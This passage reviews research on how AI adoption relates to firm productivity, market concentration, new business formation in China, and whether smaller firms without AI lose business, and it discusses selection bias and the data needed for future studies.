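In British data from 2023, firms that used AI had no visible productivity lead over those that did not. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?*, a Bennett School analysis at Cambridge, used an official survey of firms with at least 10 staff, 10% of which used AI. Larger firms and those with more structured management, such as regular performance reviews and targets, were more likely to adopt it. Productivity made little difference to adoption, and the plotted productivity distributions of users and non-users looked almost identical.

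They point out that if AI were already bringing large gains, users should have moved ahead. This holds for large gains, but a curve of this kind would not reveal a small one. In Aldasoro and colleagues' data, productivity varies so much that a fairly typical firm can have three times the average sales per employee, or a third of the average. Raising every user's productivity by 4% would hardly change the curve.

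The survey also measured AI use and productivity in the same year, so it cannot show how productive the users were beforehand. Users and non-users may have been equally productive to begin with and AI made no difference, or less productive firms may have adopted AI and caught up. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) raises a similar possibility for the largest American companies. Firms with deeper AI use do not consistently have higher revenue per employee, and outside the technology sector, firms with less productive staff may find AI more attractive.

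Other data do show that AI users are more productive. In a survey of British executives in 2025 and early 2026, Yotzov and colleagues found that a firm twice as productive as another was about four percentage points more likely to use AI, and a link remained after they allowed for size and industry. Their survey came two or more years later, when far more firms had AI, and it counted the use of any of several AI technologies. In 15 OECD countries, Calvino and colleagues also found that users were more productive, but they attribute part of the lead to better skills and earlier investment in digital technology. The British curves may differ because of their date, or because a modest link is hard to see in a plot.

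*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, found no significant difference, on average, between AI users and non-users in how likely they were to have become more productive. It counted a firm's productivity as rising if its sales had changed by more than its headcount, for example if sales grew while staff numbers stayed the same. The exception was firms in information technology and research, where even occasional users were more likely to have improved. These firms do much of their work in code and text and tend to have staff who can judge AI's output, so the result is consistent with the idea of absorptive capacity.

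### What executives report

Surveys that ask managers how AI has affected their own firm don't compare users with non-users, so selection bias is less of a problem. However, the results depend on how well managers can judge the effect.

Yotzov and colleagues found that executives in four countries put the average productivity gain from AI at 0.29% over the past three years and expected 1.4% over the next three. Executives at larger firms expected larger gains. Only a minority of firms had noticed any effect, and the small average gain comes from them.

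*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports two estimates of AI's effect on output per worker, both from a survey of nearly 750 American finance chiefs. When asked directly, they said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their estimates of its effect on revenue and staff numbers implied a gain of only 0.6%. For 2026, they expected a gain of 3.0% when asked directly, while their revenue and staffing forecasts implied 1.8%.

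| Effect of AI, as finance chiefs saw it | Fewer than 500 staff | 500 or more staff |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, 2025 | +1.7% | +2.1% |
| Revenue, 2025 | +0.5% | +1.0% |
| Revenue, 2026 (expected) | +1.8% | +1.8% |

Smaller firms thought they had gained nearly as much output per worker as large ones, but only about half as much revenue. Baslandze and colleagues think that revenue lags behind real improvements. They may be right, but saved time becomes revenue only if the firm sells it. If the accountancy practice's staff each save an hour a week and go home earlier, a partner could truthfully report higher productivity while fees stay the same. A practice with a waiting list could use that hour to serve more clients. The forecast that smaller firms will catch up in 2026 has yet to be checked against their accounts.

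### Leading firms and concentration before ChatGPT

The productivity gap between the best firms and the rest was growing long before generative AI. A 2016 OECD study by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal compared the most productive 5% of firms in each industry worldwide with all the others. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker grew by about 3% a year or slightly more at the leading firms and by well under 1% at the others. One explanation they offer is that new technology was spreading more slowly from the leaders to everyone else.

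This older trend can mislead studies of AI. Suppose that without AI, leaders would have grown by 3% a year and other firms by 0.5%. If the leaders also adopt AI first, a researcher who follows both groups for two years will find that AI users gained five percentage points on the rest, even though none of that gain is due to AI. Many of the slowest firms in 2026 were already behind before ChatGPT, though AI may well be one reason they are behind now.

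Poquiz and Nguyen stress that a leader in this sense need not be large. A five-person software firm can be among the most productive in its industry. They worry that AI may widen the gap between large and small firms even if it does not change the gap between productive and unproductive ones.

For large firms, older evidence links AI to growth. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) measured American companies' investment in AI during the 2010s by the number of employees with AI skills. Companies that invested more grew faster in sales, staff and market value, mainly by creating new products. The growth occurred mostly in larger companies, and industries with more AI investment became more concentrated. Because companies that were already growing faster may have been more likely to invest in AI, the study used companies' links with universities that were producing AI graduates, which affected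 how easily a company could hire specialists, to reduce this bias.

That is the best evidence that AI has shifted sales towards big companies, but it concerns companies that employed AI specialists, at a time when hardly any small firm could have hired them. The result may not apply to a technology that costs $25 a month. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (Babina, 2026) makes the general point that data on inventing AI and data on using it can lead to different conclusions.

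### New firms in China

Evidence on firms founded after ChatGPT's release suggests the opposite. Cai and colleagues used records of more than 12 million Chinese firms registered between 2021 and 2024 and divided the country into cells of about five square kilometres. They compared cells where someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019 with other cells in the same city, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They therefore measured exposure to AI by local expertise instead of by the jobs on a firm's payroll.

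After the release, the cells with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. That adds up to about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6% of all new firms in China. Small firms accounted for the whole increase, and registrations of large firms fell. Growth was strongest among first-time founders and in businesses that could use AI, such as retail and business services. The new firms also had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams.

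The pattern held when Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong were excluded. It largely disappeared when other patents were used in place of AI patents, so it does not simply reflect innovative neighbourhoods doing well.

"Small" here means registered capital of less than one million yuan, about $140,000. By that definition more than half of the new firms were large, so most of the "large" firms must have been small businesses by headcount. The fall in large-firm entry therefore probably means that founders needed less money to start, and it does not show that AI kept big companies out. Cai and colleagues tried other thresholds and got similar results, as one would expect if new firms of every size were starting with less capital.

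The study concludes that generative AI favours competition. That may be good for people who want to start a business, but less so for existing small firms. If five new bookkeepers open near an accountancy practice because software now does what a junior used to do, the number of small firms rises, but the practice may lose clients. The study counts registrations, so it cannot show how many of the new firms survived or whose customers they took.

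### Whether firms without AI lose business

*Beyond the hype* (Ingham, 2026) reports on a British parliamentary inquiry whose chair, Liam Byrne, said that smaller businesses were struggling to adopt AI at scale and that Britain risked falling behind competitors "if that is true". He was describing concerns the committee had heard, not a measured loss.

No study so far shows whether SMEs have lost business for lack of AI, because researchers have mostly looked at firms that use it. The closest evidence concerns prices, customers and closures.

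If AI lets firms charge less, rivals without it must cut their prices too and accept thinner margins. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence evidence from Italian firms* (2026), a Bank of Italy paper, found that AI users expected to raise their prices by less than non-users did. Ferrando and colleagues, by contrast, found that the euro area's heaviest users expected their prices to rise by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users did over the next year. Lighter users' expectations did not differ from those of non-users. Heavy users may be offering something better, or passing on the cost of AI. Both studies' results are for expected prices, and neither study measured the margins of firms without AI.

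Freelancers, the smallest businesses, may be the first to face pressure on prices. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers on online platforms. Most used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market. Clients who use the same tools know how quickly the work can be done and base the price on the shorter time. A translator who works without AI would then have to accept the lower price for the same hours of work. Thirty interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but few studies examine what clients pay.

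Freelancers can also lose work to their own customers. Teutloff and colleagues (2025), cited by Yotzov and colleagues, found that ChatGPT cut demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50%, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Many of those customers presumably did the writing themselves. Adopting AI would not have protected a freelancer from losing that work, and it would not protect an accountancy practice from losing a shopkeeper who starts doing the books with an AI assistant. Research on lagging firms needs to separate business that goes to rivals with AI from business that disappears because customers do the work themselves.

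Surveys can miss firms that have closed. Suppose ten practices have no AI and three of them close because they cannot compete. Their clients move to the nearest practice, so some of the remaining seven may be busier. A survey the following year would cover only the seven healthy firms, and waiting to adopt AI would appear to have done no harm. The results for AI users can be skewed in the same way, because firms ruined by an expensive AI project also drop out of the average.

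Part of the 4.1% gap between AI users and non-users in Aldasoro and colleagues' study could reflect harm to non-users. The study compares firms in the same country and sector, so any loss to non-users would count as part of the users' gain. It found no such gap among small firms, so it gives no sign that small users took business from small non-users. It did not test whether large users took business from small firms.

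Company data could allow the comparison between towns that no trial has yet made. If accountancy practices without AI grew by 4% a year in towns where few others use it and by 1% in otherwise similar towns where most do, their rivals' AI would have reduced their growth by three percentage points. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* proposes a version of this test, which compares firms that have little exposure to AI but whose rivals in the same industry and province differ in exposure. It uses exposure instead of actual adoption because practices in a thriving town might buy AI just because they can afford it. So far the test has been run only on invented data, which shows that the method can be carried out but not what it would find in real companies.

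To run it on real firms, researchers would need the year each firm adopted AI, what it used AI for, and its sales and profits for several years before and after. They would also need the location of each firm's competitors and the records of firms that closed, including the reason where possible, since some close because the owner retires rather than because competitors beat them. Statistics offices have much of this in separate files. The biggest gap is in data on firms with fewer than 10 staff, which the main European survey of business technology mostly leaves out.

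Researchers would need different records to study lost contracts. Public tenders are the most promising source, because governments often publish who won and sometimes who else bid. If researchers knew which bidders used AI, they could check whether a small engineering firm without it began losing tenders it used to win, and whether it lost on price, on speed or because the buyer had started asking for AI. Private customers rarely explain why they left, so researchers would have to ask the former customers of a business like the accountancy practice.
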